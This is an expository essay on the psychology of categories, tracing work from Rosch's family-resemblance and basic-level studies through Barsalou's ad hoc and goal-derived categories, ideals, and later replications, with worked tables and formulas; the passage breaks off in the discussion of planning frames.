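# Goal-derived and ad hoc categories, and how human concepts depend on the task

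## The 1970s view: categories follow clusters in the world

Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common, and people do not ordinarily think of them as a group. When a house catches fire, they become a group of things to save. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou opens his encyclopedia entry *Ad Hoc Categories* (2026) with this example. By contrast, anyone can see that robins, pigeons and hawks belong together, without a special situation to prompt the grouping.

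Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over where categories come from. People may simply notice groups of similar things that already exist in the world, they may create categories to suit what they are trying to do, or they may do both, in a mixture that varies from category to category. If categories come mostly from the world, two learners with very different goals, whether people or machines, should still end up with much the same categories, but there is no reason to expect this if categories come mostly from goals.

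A category is a set of things that someone treats as alike for some purpose. A concept is the mental representation a person uses to think about a category, though people also have concepts that don't correspond to categories, such as those of single individuals and of properties like length (*Concepts*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). An exemplar is a single member of a category, such as robin for birds. Birds, fruit and furniture are common taxonomic categories, meaning familiar ones whose members share many features. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A category's graded structure is the range of typicality from its best examples to its doubtful ones.

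### Features come in clusters

Many earlier philosophers and psychologists assumed that a category has a definition, a short list of features that every member has, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. Many psychologists and anthropologists also assumed that cultures draw the boundaries between categories more or less arbitrarily. The anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote in 1964 that a young child perceives its surroundings as a continuum until adults teach it a grid of names that divides them into separate things.

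Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her collaborators rejected both assumptions. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that a view like Leach's would be reasonable only if the world had no structure, with every feature equally likely to occur with every other. But some features tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, and things that look like chairs are more likely to be good to sit on than things that look like cats. This clustering of features is the correlational structure of the environment, and Rosch and her collaborators held that common categories correspond to the clusters.

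An invented table of six animals and nine features shows what they meant. The last column counts how many of the four birds have each feature.

| Feature | Robin | Sparrow | Hawk | Penguin | Trout | Salmon | Birds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | 4 |
| Beak | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | 4 |
| Flies | yes | yes | yes | | | | 3 |
| Sings | yes | yes | | | | | 2 |
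| Talons | | | yes | | | | 1 |
| Flippers | | | | yes | | | 1 |
| Swims | | | | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Gills | | | | | yes | yes | 0 |
| Fins | | | | | yes | yes | 0 |

Nine yes-or-no features allow 512 combinations, but the six animals in the table use only four of them. Four of the six animals have beaks, so if features were independent, an animal with gills would have a two-in-three chance of having a beak, the same as an animal with feathers. In the table, every feathered animal has a beak and no gilled animal does. Someone who had never heard the words "bird" and "fish" could sort the animals into two groups from these features alone. The grouping would also be useful, because seeing feathers would then be a good reason to expect a beak.

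Clusters exist at several levels of generality (furniture, chair, kitchen chair), and Rosch and colleagues argued that one level is the most useful. They measured this by cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. In the table, a beak has a validity of 1 for birds because every beaked animal is a bird, while swimming has a validity of 1/3. A category's total is the sum of the validities of its features. Furniture has a low total because its members share few features. Kitchen chair also has a low total, because legs, a seat and a back don't distinguish it from a living-room chair. Chair has the highest total of the three, and Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level.

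They tested the idea by asking 200 students to list the features of things named at each of three levels, and then had judges correct the lists. The corrected lists had no features for furniture, an average of 7 for chairs, tables and lamps, and 7.8 for narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs, so nearly all of the gain came between furniture and the middle level. When other students named pictures, they used the name from this middle, or basic, level almost 99 times in 100, though a further group from the same pool knew nearly all the broader and narrower names.

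### Typical members resemble the other members

A year earlier, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had asked what makes some members of a category more typical than others. They took their answer from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things a word applies to need not share any one feature. Like members of a family, the first can resemble the second in one way, and the second can resemble the third in another. Rosch and Mervis proposed that the most typical members of a category share the most features with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

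Their score for family resemblance is simple to compute. For each feature, count the members of the category that have it. Then, for any one member, add up the counts of the features it has. In symbols, if F(x) is the set of features of member x, and n(f) is the number of members with feature f, the score of x is the sum of n(f) over every f in F(x). The robin in the table has feathers (4), a beak (4), flight (3) and song (2):

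4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13

The sparrow also scores 13, the hawk 12 and the penguin 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The penguin scores lowest because few other birds have flippers or swim, not because it has fewer features. Each bird has four. In Rosch and Mervis's real data, too, typical and atypical members had about the same number of features but differed in how many other members shared them. Swimming also makes the penguin a less typical bird because fish share that feature.

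The score can also serve as a measure of similarity. The robin shares four features with the sparrow, three with the hawk and two with the penguin, for a total of nine. Adding the robin's own four features gives 13 again. Because every bird here has the same number of features, ranking the birds by score gives the same order as ranking them by mean similarity to the other birds. Psychologists describe a member that ranks high on this measure as close to the category's central tendency, or average.

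For real categories, Rosch and Mervis used furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing, with 20 members of each. The vehicles, for example, ranged in typicality from car to elevator. 400 students each listed the features of six items, with a minute and a half per item, and Rosch and Mervis compared the resulting scores with earlier typicality ratings by other people. The two orderings matched closely, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the score treats the step from one member to two as equal to the step from 18 to 19, they also recomputed everything with logarithms of the counts, and the correlations hardly changed.

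The same data gave little support to the idea that categories have definitions. In four of the six categories only one feature held for all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Yet people who heard about the result tended to insist that there must be many features common to all. Rosch and Mervis explained that people think of the most typical members, which do share many features, and so feel that the category has a definition. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two.

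These correlations don't establish what causes what. People might notice more of the common features in things they already regard as good examples. So Rosch and Mervis also made up categories from meaningless strings of letters and digits, which let them control the amount of overlap. Students learned to sort the strings into two categories. In one design, the strings with the highest scores drew an average of 2.4 errors each during learning, and those with the lowest drew 9.5. After practice, the students still took 532 milliseconds to classify the high-scoring strings and 765 for the low-scoring ones, and they ranked the high-scoring strings as better examples. When all the strings in a category had equal scores, these differences disappeared. This is good evidence that overlap alone can produce typicality. It doesn't show that typicality always comes from overlap, and Rosch and Mervis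 expected frequency and the salience of particular features to play some part.

Typicality affects much of what people do with categories. In her 1978 review of the evidence, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch reported that people are quicker to confirm that typical members belong to a category, and that they name those members first when asked for a list. Children also seem to learn good examples before poor ones. Typicality even affects grammar, since it sounds natural to say that a penguin is technically a bird but wrong to say the same of a robin.

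### Why different learners should agree

If this is right, the clusters are a fact about the environment, and every learner with a limited memory has the same reason to follow them, because a category that matches a cluster allows many predictions from one observation. A cook, a soldier and a child would all benefit from having a category of birds, largely regardless of what each wants from birds.

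Rosch and colleagues claimed that the principle is universal, but they expected the contents of categories to vary with environment, senses and knowledge. A dog smells distinctions that no human can, and its world has clusters of features that ours lacks. One of their subjects, a former airplane mechanic, could list far more features of airplanes than the other students could. He normally pictured a plane's underside and engines, but he could also take an ordinary person's view and list the features that all airplanes share. The city students treated "tree" as the basic level, whereas anthropologists working with people who live closer to the land had found it at "oak" and "maple".

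In each of these cases, the structure exists in the world, and learners differ in how much of it they pick up. On the 1976 account, people can overlook or exaggerate a correlation between features, but they cannot create one where none exists. Goals play a modest role by directing attention and helping to settle which differences are too small to matter. If a goal grouped things from many unrelated clusters, as saving possessions from a house fire does, the grouping would have to count as an exception or as something other than ordinary categorization.

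By 1978 Rosch had become less sure that the features themselves were there in the world. Some features her subjects listed made sense only to someone who already had the category. Nobody would pick out the "seat" of a chair without knowing what a chair is. A piano is "large" for furniture but small for a building. And "you eat on it", said of a table, requires some knowledge of what people do at tables. She still held that wings and feathers go together in the world as people perceive it. But if what counts as a feature depends partly on people's activities, then counting features can't independently test whether categories come from the world. The invented table has the same weakness, since whoever draws it up chooses the rows. If it had rows for "lives in the house", "irreplaceable" and "can be carried in one arm", and columns for cats and photograph albums, other clusters might appear.

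### Which categories the evidence came from

The choice of materials also limits what these experiments can establish. Rosch and Mervis used the six most common categories of concrete nouns in English. Rosch and colleagues started from a similar list, then removed any broad category that cut across many others, such as food. They kept only items for which five judges, who had to supply the broader category themselves, all named the same one. These steps were sensible for a study of how categories nest inside one another, but they also removed most of the cases in which a category might have ignored the clusters. The results are therefore strong evidence that common taxonomic categories follow correlational structure, but very little evidence about categories in general.

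Use still played some part in the categories that remained. Ten features survived the judges' corrections across musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles, each taken as a whole. Seven of them concerned what the things are for, such as "you wear it" for clothing.

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, observed that research on natural categories had been mostly limited to categories such as birds, furniture and fruit. He studied categories that people make up for a goal, such as things to take from a burning home. Seventeen years later, Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, still described past research as almost exclusively about concepts of objects named by nouns.

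## 1983: categories made up for a goal

Barsalou counted a category as ad hoc if it cuts across the correlational structure of the environment and most people rarely or never think of it. The category "things to take from a burning home" meets both conditions. It groups a dog with a stereo, although the dog has far more in common with other mammals, most of which are outside the category. Few people have ever had to draw up such a list.

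A category can have mixed members without being new to the person using it. Someone holding a first garage sale has to work out what to sell. By the fifth sale, the category of things to sell is familiar, though its members are as mixed as ever. The category is goal-derived at both sales, but it is ad hoc only at the first, because "goal-derived" is the broader term.

To explain how people handle such categories, Barsalou proposed a model that combines a comparison with a network of memories. The comparison takes place on the spot, between the concept of the category and the concept of a possible member. He borrowed the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 account of similarity, in which two things are more alike the more features they share and the fewer features belong to only one of them. If A and B are the two sets of features, then

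similarity = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

where f adds up the weights of the features in a set, and the Greek letters fix how much shared and unshared features count. Suppose that someone in a burning house has just put together the concept "irreplaceable and easy to carry", that no other features matter, and that all the weights are 1. A photograph album has both features and scores 2. A huge family portrait has one and lacks the other, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0, and an ordinary wardrobe scores −2. The three things now have an order, although the person has never compared them before.

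The network holds whatever a person has learned from using the category. Some links run from a category to its members, so that "furniture" brings a chair to mind. Others run from members to the category, as when "oak, maple, pine" suggests trees. Still others connect the features that make up the category's concept, such as wings, feathers and flight. All these links get stronger with frequent and recent use, so birds have strong links of every kind and a new category has hardly any.

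If the model is right, a new category should have as clear a typicality gradient as birds do, but people should have trouble noticing it, remembering it and finding its members. People could easily have treated an ad hoc category as a bare list instead, with each thing either on it or off it.

Barsalou picked the categories for his experiments by hand. Nobody can list all the possible ad hoc categories, so he could not sample them at random, and he claimed only that some of them behave as he found. The categories he picked vary widely. "Ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" serves a definite goal that few students have had, while "things that have a smell" serves no particular goal. People think fairly often about what "can be eaten", a category he used in a memory experiment.

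### Typicality in brand-new categories

In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates worked through eight sets of six items. Each set came with the name of a category and a short story about someone who needed it. In one story, Martin has lived in California for over a year without making a good friend, and the items under "ways to make friends" included joining a card club, having a garage sale and getting convicted of burglary. The students circled the items that belonged and then ranked all six from best example to worst.

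The students' rankings agreed at .87, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). That figure somewhat overstates the result, because many of the items obviously didn't belong, and anyone would rank a burglary conviction below a card club. For the clear members alone, agreement was .54, which is better evidence for a gradient inside the category and still substantial for a category the students had probably never thought about. They even agreed somewhat (.37) on which clear nonmembers were furthest from belonging.

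Four of the sets also contained items that Barsalou expected to be doubtful, such as moving to Reno to escape Mafia killers in Las Vegas. To measure agreement about membership, he gave each item +1 for every student who circled it and −1 for every student who didn't, then divided the absolute value of the total by 12. Five of the eight doubtful items averaged .17, equivalent to a split of seven against five, while the other items in those sets averaged .96. He put the score for pure guessing at .04, but that leaves out the random variation in a group of only 12. Twelve students guessing at random would score about .23 on average, so agreement on these five items was no better than chance. As he acknowledged, a divided group doesn't prove that any one student was unsure, since each might have been confidently using a slightly different definition.

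Barsalou next compared ad hoc categories with common ones, such as birds and tools. Another 24 students judged the typicality of six members from each of nine common and nine ad hoc categories. Half rated the members from 1 to 7, and the average correlation between two students' ratings was .50 for the common categories and .56 for the ad hoc ones. The other half ranked the members, with agreement of .57 for the common categories and .54 for the ad hoc ones. Nine categories of each type are too few to rule out a small difference in agreement, but there is no hint of one, since agreement was slightly higher for ad hoc categories in the ratings and slightly lower in the rankings. The ratings were also spread about as widely in ad hoc categories as in common ones.

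This changes what typicality can be evidence for. Rosch and Mervis had shown that overlap among the members of a category can produce a gradient. But if categories that ignore the clusters have gradients that are just as clear, then finding a gradient is no reason to think that a category follows a cluster. (He already had evidence that typicality in these categories depends on the goal and not on family resemblance.)

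A category can also have a gradient even if it has a clear definition. "Things that can float" is well defined, yet students agreed that some floating things are better examples than others. Barsalou suggested that members can differ in how strongly or how often they meet the same requirement. Coffee smells more strongly than milk, and a sailboat spends more of its time floating than a basketball does.

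### Thinking of members

Ad hoc and common categories differed much more when students had to supply the members themselves. Barsalou asked 20 students for the first four members that came to mind in each of the 18 categories. The 80 answers per category included an average of 20.33 different items for common categories and 37.00 for ad hoc ones. In a common category, 84% of the students gave the most popular answer, compared with 56% in an ad hoc category. When 12 new students had 15 seconds per category to list as many members as they could, they wrote an average of 5.67 for common categories and 4.22 for ad hoc ones.

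Weak links between a category and its members would explain this, but so might the size of the categories. Far more things have a smell than are fruit, so two people listing things that smell are less likely to name the same ones. Barsalou replied that typicality rankings matched the frequency of naming more closely for common categories (a correlation of .90) than for ad hoc ones (.65), as we would expect if long use had tied the best examples especially strongly to their category. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

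Larger studies have since found differences in the same direction. Sôro (2019), in *Memory Illusions and the Malleability of Categorical Knowledge*, collected answers from 425 students in Lisbon for 10 taxonomic categories and 63 ad hoc ones. In the taxonomic categories, 79% of the students gave the most popular answer and 42% the fifth most popular. In ad hoc categories that drew on several taxonomic ones, the figures were 70% and 30%. The gap was statistically significant only for the fourth and fifth most popular answers, so it looks smaller than it did in 1983. This may be partly because the Lisbon students could list as many members as they liked, which gave the popular answers more chances to turn up.

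Smith, Chandolia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative insight*, found a much bigger gap. They gave 52 American students three minutes for each category. The students produced 417 different answers across four taxonomic categories and 1,120 across four ad hoc ones, although each student wrote about as many answers per category (20.09 and 18.19). But only the instructions for the ad hoc categories asked for unusual and imaginative answers, and all the students did the taxonomic categories first. The ad hoc categories also included liquids and green things, which are again broad categories with no specific goal. The result is probably right about the direction of the difference but is a poor guide to its size.

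Barsalou suggested that when people have no stored links from a category to its members, they generate candidates from categories they know well and test each one. To find a restaurant with a view of the sunset, they might go through the local Indian restaurants, then the seafood restaurants, and check each for large windows, a western exposure and an unobstructed view. None of his experiments tested this directly, but it fits the slower and more varied answers. It would also mean that ad hoc categories depend on ordinary ones, and that two people with different goals could form very different temporary categories from the same familiar ones.

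### Remembering members

In his third experiment, Barsalou controlled the members of each category, which avoids most of the problem with category size. He had 36 students learn 48 words in 12 clusters of four. One group saw common categories, each preceded by its name (vegetables: potato, corn, celery, spinach). Another saw ad hoc categories, also with names, and a third saw unrelated words (grease, spider, admiral, copper) with a row of Xs in place of a name. On average, the words in the three lists were about equally common and equally easy to picture. After a three-minute filler task, the students wrote down every word they could remember. Students with named categories then saw the names and tried again.

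| Average per student | Unrelated words | Ad hoc | Common | Ad hoc, with names | Common, with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | .33 | .42 | .58 | .59 | .73 |
| Clusters with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 7.33 | 7.33 | 9.42 | 10.75 | 11.75 |
| Words recalled from each such cluster (of 4) | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 2.96 |
| Wrong words added | 1.08 | 0.92 | 2.42 | 1.44 | 3.50 |

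In the second row, students without the names in front of them recalled words from no more of the ad hoc categories than of the random clusters (7.33 in both cases), even though they had seen the name of every ad hoc category a few minutes earlier. When they did recall words from a category, they recalled more from an ad hoc category than from a random cluster (2.72 against 2.15). So an ad hoc category could organize the words, but was itself hard to remember. Ad hoc categories had longer names, which might have made them harder to remember, but Barsalou found almost no relation between a name's length and recall within each type. This is a weak check, because there were only 12 categories of each type.

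The category names helped students remember many categories they had forgotten, but students with ad hoc lists still recalled fewer words than students with common ones (.59 against .73). Weak links from a category to its members would produce this difference. The wrong words also fit this explanation, because strong links bring to mind members that weren't on the list, and students with common categories added more than twice as many of these as students with ad hoc ones.

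Ishiguro, Guitard and Saint-Aubin (2025), in *Examining the semantic relatedness effect on working memory with ad hoc categories*, used category labels as the experimental variable. A trio such as "bone, fly, car" seems unrelated until someone supplies the label "things that dogs chase", so researchers can give the label to some people and withhold it from others. They can't do this reliably with common categories, because anyone who reads "penguin, giraffe, goat" is likely to think of animals unprompted. In working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds, the label slightly improved memory for the items in two of four experiments and had no effect in another. Its effect on long-term memory was substantial. A label that people have only just received can evidently serve as a retrieval cue, though it seems to help little over a few seconds.

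Ad hoc categories can also produce false memories. In a standard method for studying these, people read a list of related words and later claim to recognize a related word that wasn't on it. Psychologists had usually explained this by associations that existed before the experiment. In *Ad hoc categories and false memories*, also a chapter of the Lisbon thesis, Soro, Ferreira and colleagues (2017) used lists of things that go together only for a purpose, such as going for a picnic. People falsely recognized missing members at considerable rates, even when they had never seen the category's name. The effect remained when Soro and colleagues controlled for how readily the listed words call the missing word to mind.

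The difference between recall and recognition may explain why ad hoc lists led to false memories here, when students given such lists in 1983 recalled hardly any wrong words. To add a wrong word in recall, a person has to think of it, which requires a link from the category. In a recognition test, the word is already there, and the person only has to feel that it fits. That feeling may be enough for an ad hoc category to cause an error. Sôro noted that the false memories were still fewer than taxonomic lists usually produce.

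The thesis then takes up a harder case, in which a goal picks out part of a familiar category, such as sports that are good for backache. A word typical of the ordinary category now competes with one typical of the goal-derived category. When Sôro gave people lists that mixed typical members of both, the goal-derived name alone did not lead them to falsely recognize many words that suited the goal. They falsely recognized more of these words than words typical of the ordinary category only when the name and the listed members both fit the goal. The pattern held under time pressure, so careful rejection of the more obvious words probably doesn't explain it. People seem to default to a familiar category even when the same things could be grouped by a goal.

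### Seeing what things have in common

In his last experiment, Barsalou reversed the task by giving 24 students 14 sets of four items and asking what category, if any, each set belonged to. Eight sets came from ad hoc categories, three came from common categories and three were random. One ad hoc set was moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students saw only the items. The other half first read a story, which for this set was about Roy, who has double-crossed the Mafia and will be dead in a week if he stays in Las Vegas.

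Students rated the ease of finding an ad hoc category at 4.29 out of 7 without the stories and 6.33 with them. They also agreed much more on what the category was. Judges grouped labels that meant the same thing, and Barsalou used the groups to calculate a score that equals 1 when all the labels name one category. With the stories, the score rose from .59 to .90. For 12 labels, this is a drop from almost six different categories to just over two. Common categories were easy to find either way, with ratings of 6.94 without a story and 6.83 with one.

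The stories almost named the categories. Martin's story is about trouble making friends, and the category is ways to make friends. Some of the improvement must come simply from reading the theme just before the items. But people who have a goal in everyday life know what it is, so the stories are a reasonable stand-in. Without a story, students had several competing ideas of what the items had in common, which never happened with apples, oranges, bananas and peaches.

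Barsalou thought it was good that things don't call up every category they belong to. A chair can serve as emergency firewood or prop a door open, but it would be very distracting to think of this every time you saw a chair. He proposed that an apple brings "fruit" to mind in any situation, but "things to take on a picnic" only when someone has a picnic in mind. One thing can belong to many categories at once, which is called cross-classification, and the current goal determines which of the less familiar ones come to mind. The stories even affected common categories slightly. Students who read them tended to write labels like "John's favorite fruit", while the others just wrote "fruit".

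An object's familiar category can keep people from seeing other uses for it. In a classic puzzle, people have to fix a candle to a wall, and one solution is to use the tack box as a support. Many see the box only as a container. Chrysikou (2005), in *Goal-Derived Categorization as Predictor of Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether practice in making goal-derived categories would help people solve seven such puzzles. Of 140 undergraduates, half practised putting items into secondary categories that serve a goal as well as into their usual ones. For 35 of these 70, the practice items included objects from the puzzles. The other 70 students looked for figures hidden in drawings or did a word-association test.

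Both groups with category practice solved notably more puzzles than the others, and the benefit remained after Chrysikou adjusted for gender and college entrance scores. Training, gender and scores together accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. *When shoes become hammers* (Chrysikou, 2006) also reports an experiment with 80 people in which training improved performance even though participants were not told it was related to the puzzles. It is less certain that building categories caused the improvement. Hidden figures and word association give no practice in thinking of unusual uses, and such practice might help with these puzzles even if people don't form a category.

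### What a week of practice does

The ad hoc categories in the memory experiments were unfamiliar and also cut across the clusters, and either property might have made them hard to remember. Barsalou and the psychologist Brian Ross had begun to separate the two. Their test relies on the fact that people who have studied a list of words can say fairly accurately how many fruits or birds were on it, even if nobody warned them that the question was coming. The usual explanation is that each word automatically activates its category, and memory records how often this happens.

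Ross and Barsalou at first found that people could not estimate these numbers for ad hoc categories. After a week of using the categories repeatedly, people could estimate them as well as they could for common categories. The members had no more features in common at the end of the week than at the start, so the change must have come from use. This work was still in progress when Barsalou described it in 1983, but it suggests that the fact that a category comes to mind automatically is not evidence that it follows a cluster in the world.

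Conversely, categories such as furniture do follow clusters, but young children have not yet used them much. Barsalou cited a 1982 dissertation in which children with weak memory structures for common categories did much worse on standard taxonomic tasks than children with strong ones.

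## 1985 to 1991: ideals, and how a goal builds a category

Practice makes a category quicker to use, but it can't explain why some members are better examples than others, because people find better and worse examples even in categories they have never used before, such as ways of escaping the Mafia. In *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* (1985), Barsalou compared the three possible explanations named in the title.

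Rosch and Mervis had explained typicality by central tendency, according to which a member is typical if it resembles the other members. An ideal is the value of a feature that would best serve the category's goal, such as zero calories for foods to eat on a diet. Frequency of instantiation is how often people encounter a thing as a member of the category, not how familiar it is in general. Most people see chairs more often than logs, but they see logs on fires more often than they see chairs on fires, so a log has the higher frequency as a member of "firewood".

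An invented set of four diet foods shows how far an ideal can depart from an average.

| Food | Calories in a serving | Distance from the average (70) | Distance from the ideal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celery | 10 | 60 (third) | 10 (first) |
| Grapefruit | 50 | 20 (second) | 50 (second) |
| Plain yogurt | 80 | 10 (first) | 80 (third) |
| Chicken breast | 140 | 70 (fourth) | 140 (fourth) |

If typicality depends on the average, yogurt is the best example of a diet food and celery is nearly as poor an example as chicken. Celery becomes the best example if typicality depends on the ideal, which is zero calories. If the dieter gives up meat, the average without chicken falls to about 47 calories and grapefruit becomes closest to it, but the remaining foods keep the same order by distance from zero.

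Unlike an average, which depends on the members a person knows, an ideal depends on the goal. People who started a diet this morning may not know any suitable foods, but they can already describe the perfect one, even though hardly any real food comes close to it. This would explain how a new category can have a gradient.

### Separating the three

Barsalou used nine goal-derived categories, such as things to take from one's home during a fire, and nine common taxonomic ones, such as weapons and vegetables. People rated each member's typicality, or how good an example it was of its category. For central tendency, Barsalou collected ratings of how similar the members were to one another and averaged each member's similarity to all the rest. This average covers every way the members might be alike, whereas the table of foods uses only one feature. For the ideal, he chose one quality per category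 that seemed to serve its purpose, such as value for things to take from a fire, and people rated every member on it. People also rated how often each thing occurs as a member of its category. These frequency ratings predicted typicality much better than separate ratings of general familiarity did.

The three measures overlap. An effective weapon probably resembles other weapons, and people probably come across it as a weapon more often. So typicality could rise with effectiveness even if people ignored effectiveness when judging typicality.

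Barsalou dealt with this problem by using partial correlations, which measure the relation that remains between two measures after allowing for others. To calculate one for ideals, one first predicts each weapon's typicality from its central tendency and frequency, and subtracts the prediction from the real rating. One then does the same for its effectiveness and correlates the two sets of differences. The result is positive if weapons that are more effective than predicted also tend to be more typical than predicted.

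When there is only one other measure to allow for, the formula is short. If T is typicality, I is closeness to the ideal, C is central tendency and r is the ordinary correlation between two of them, then

partial correlation of T and I = (r(T,I) − r(T,C) × r(I,C)) / √((1 − r(T,C)²) × (1 − r(I,C)²))

Suppose that typicality correlates at .60 with the ideal and .80 with central tendency, and that these two correlate at .70 with each other. The partial correlation between typicality and the ideal, controlling for central tendency, is then (.60 − .56) / √(.36 × .51), or about .09, so the apparently strong effect of the ideal almost disappears. Barsalou controlled for two other measures at once, but the principle is the same.

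| Partial correlation with typicality | Central tendency | Ideal | Frequency of instantiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-derived categories (average of nine) | .05 | .44 | .51 |
| Things to take from a fire | .29 | .47 | .41 |
| Taxonomic categories (average of nine) | .71 | .45 | .36 |

In goal-derived categories, resemblance to the other members, or central tendency, contributed almost nothing of its own. Squaring a measure's partial correlation gives the share it explains of the variation left over by the other measures. Central tendency explained roughly half of that variation in taxonomic categories and less than 1% in goal-derived ones. Things to take from a fire were something of an exception, with a partial correlation of .29, which means the other eight goal-derived categories averaged about .02.

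More surprisingly, ideals mattered as much in the taxonomic categories (.45) as in the goal-derived ones (.44), so the two types differ mainly in central tendency. Weapons had the strongest link to an ideal (.91), but the other eight taxonomic categories still averaged about .39. Rosch and Mervis had found that family resemblance matched typicality more closely for weapons than for any other category they studied. They hadn't measured how effective the weapons were, so they couldn't have seen that effectiveness also mattered.

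For vegetables, Barsalou used how much people like each one as the ideal, and the correlation was −.02. His entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now gives "maximally nutritious" as the ideal and cites the 1985 paper, but that paper didn't test nutrition. The near-zero correlation could mean that no ideal affects how people grade vegetables, or that liking was the wrong ideal to test.

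The frequency ratings also call for caution. Few people have watched anyone save possessions from a burning house, so when asked how often people save photograph albums, they can base their answer on little except how much an album would be worth saving. In that category, at least, rated frequency may partly be a second measure of the ideal, or of typicality itself.

### The same people under two descriptions

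Correlations don't show which factor causes the other. People might call a gun effective because it is the first weapon they think of. Barsalou's second experiment therefore used made-up categories of people who differed in how often they jogged or read the newspaper. Some students learned that these people were physical education teachers and current events teachers. Others learned that the same people were two types of computer programmer.

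Jogging is somewhat relevant to teaching physical education but irrelevant to programming. When the category's description made jogging or reading relevant, students judged the keenest joggers or readers to be the best examples. Otherwise, a person's typicality depended on how closely they resembled the other members. The categories contained the same people under both descriptions, so the change in description must have caused the change in typicality.

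This is much stronger evidence than the correlations, but it leaves some doubt about how the description affected the results. Students already had an idea of what physical education teachers were like, and a keen jogger may have resembled the ones they knew. The results would then reflect central tendency again, with the average taken over people from outside the experiment.

Other researchers later found that ideals affect typicality in personality traits such as extroversion, in consumer products, and in experts' judgments of trees. According to Barsalou's encyclopedia entry, family resemblance matters mainly in common taxonomic categories. If so, the family-resemblance account from the 1970s described one type of category well, but even there it left out ideals, which depend on people's purposes.

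### Finding the ideal in the data

The main weakness of the 1985 study is that Barsalou picked each ideal by intuition. He also picked only one per category, although people saving things from a fire might care about both what is valuable and what they can carry. A poor guess would make ideals look less important than they are.

Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, avoided the guess by inferring the ideal from people's ratings. They first used judgments of similarity to make a map of each category, on which every member is a point and similar members lie close together. They made versions of each map with different numbers of dimensions, from two to eight. They then compared three rules for predicting typicality from a member's position:

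- Under the prototype rule, a member is more typical the closer it lies to the average position of all the members.
- Under the exemplar rule, a member's typicality is the sum of its similarities to the individual members. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, so near neighbors count most.
- Under the ideal rule, the map has a best direction, and a member is more typical the farther it lies in that direction.

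The prototype and exemplar rules are both versions of central tendency. For the ideal rule, if x₁, x₂ and so on are a member's coordinates, and v₁, v₂ and so on give the direction, then

typicality = (x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …) / √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

On an invented two-dimensional map with an ideal direction of (3, 4), a member at (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and a member at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / 5 = 4.8. Under this rule, moving farther in the ideal direction always makes a member more typical, even if it ends up far from all the others. Under the other two rules, a member far from the rest is a poor example.

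Voorspoels and colleagues used 11 taxonomic categories and 10 that they called ad hoc, though some of the ad hoc ones, such as wedding gifts, are familiar to nearly everyone. About 30 people rated how typical the members of each category were. A flexible rule can fit almost any data with the right settings, so the researchers scored each rule by its average fit over all possible settings instead of its best fit.

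In three categories, the winning rule changed with the number of dimensions. In the other 18, the results mostly agreed with Barsalou's:

| | Clear results | Exemplar rule best | Ideal rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic categories | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| "Ad hoc" categories | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The taxonomic exception was birds according to the paper's results, although its discussion lists fish. The goal-derived exceptions were weapons for hunting and things for baking an apple pie. Hunting weapons may be so well established as a category that they behave like a taxonomic one. For the apple pie, the prototype rule did about as well as the exemplar rule, and none of the three rules predicted typicality well. The ideal rule predicted typicality best in seven categories. In five of them, its best predictions correlated above .6 with people's ratings, but the correlations were lower for ways to win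 an election and for transport between Brussels and London.

This is useful support because nobody had to decide beforehand what the ideal was, but it's unclear what the direction on the map stands for. Typicality rises toward one edge of the category, as it should if people have an ideal in mind, but the model can't confirm that the goal is best served at that edge. The researchers also collected the similarity data differently for the two types of category, which could explain some of the difference between them. People rated the similarity of taxonomic members directly, but they sorted the members of the other categories into piles, because the researchers thought it might make little sense to rate how similar tissues are to candy.

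The exemplar rule's better performance in taxonomic categories doesn't contradict Barsalou's figure of .45, because he measured what ideals add to resemblance, whereas Voorspoels and colleagues tested the two against each other. In his encyclopedia entry, Barsalou cites a 2013 paper by the same three researchers as confirming his original conclusions.

Another way to avoid guessing is to infer people's criteria from their choices. Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2023) did this in *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*, for categories such as foods to buy on a diet and belongings to save from a burning house. Their type of model allows different people to use different criteria. That seems right for a fire, where one person might save what is expensive and another what is irreplaceable, so averaging the two would produce an ideal that neither person has.

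### From a goal to a set of candidates

A new category's ideal can't come from its members. To explain where it does come from, Barsalou argued in his 1991 chapter *Deriving categories to achieve goals* that people make these categories while planning. His encyclopedia entry illustrates the process with a holiday.

A person who decides to take a trip first calls up a frame, a stored outline of what that sort of event involves. The frame has slots, which Barsalou calls attributes, for the destination, the transport, what to pack and so on. The person has to fill every slot before leaving, but the frame alone doesn't determine what goes in them, and almost anywhere on Earth could be the destination.

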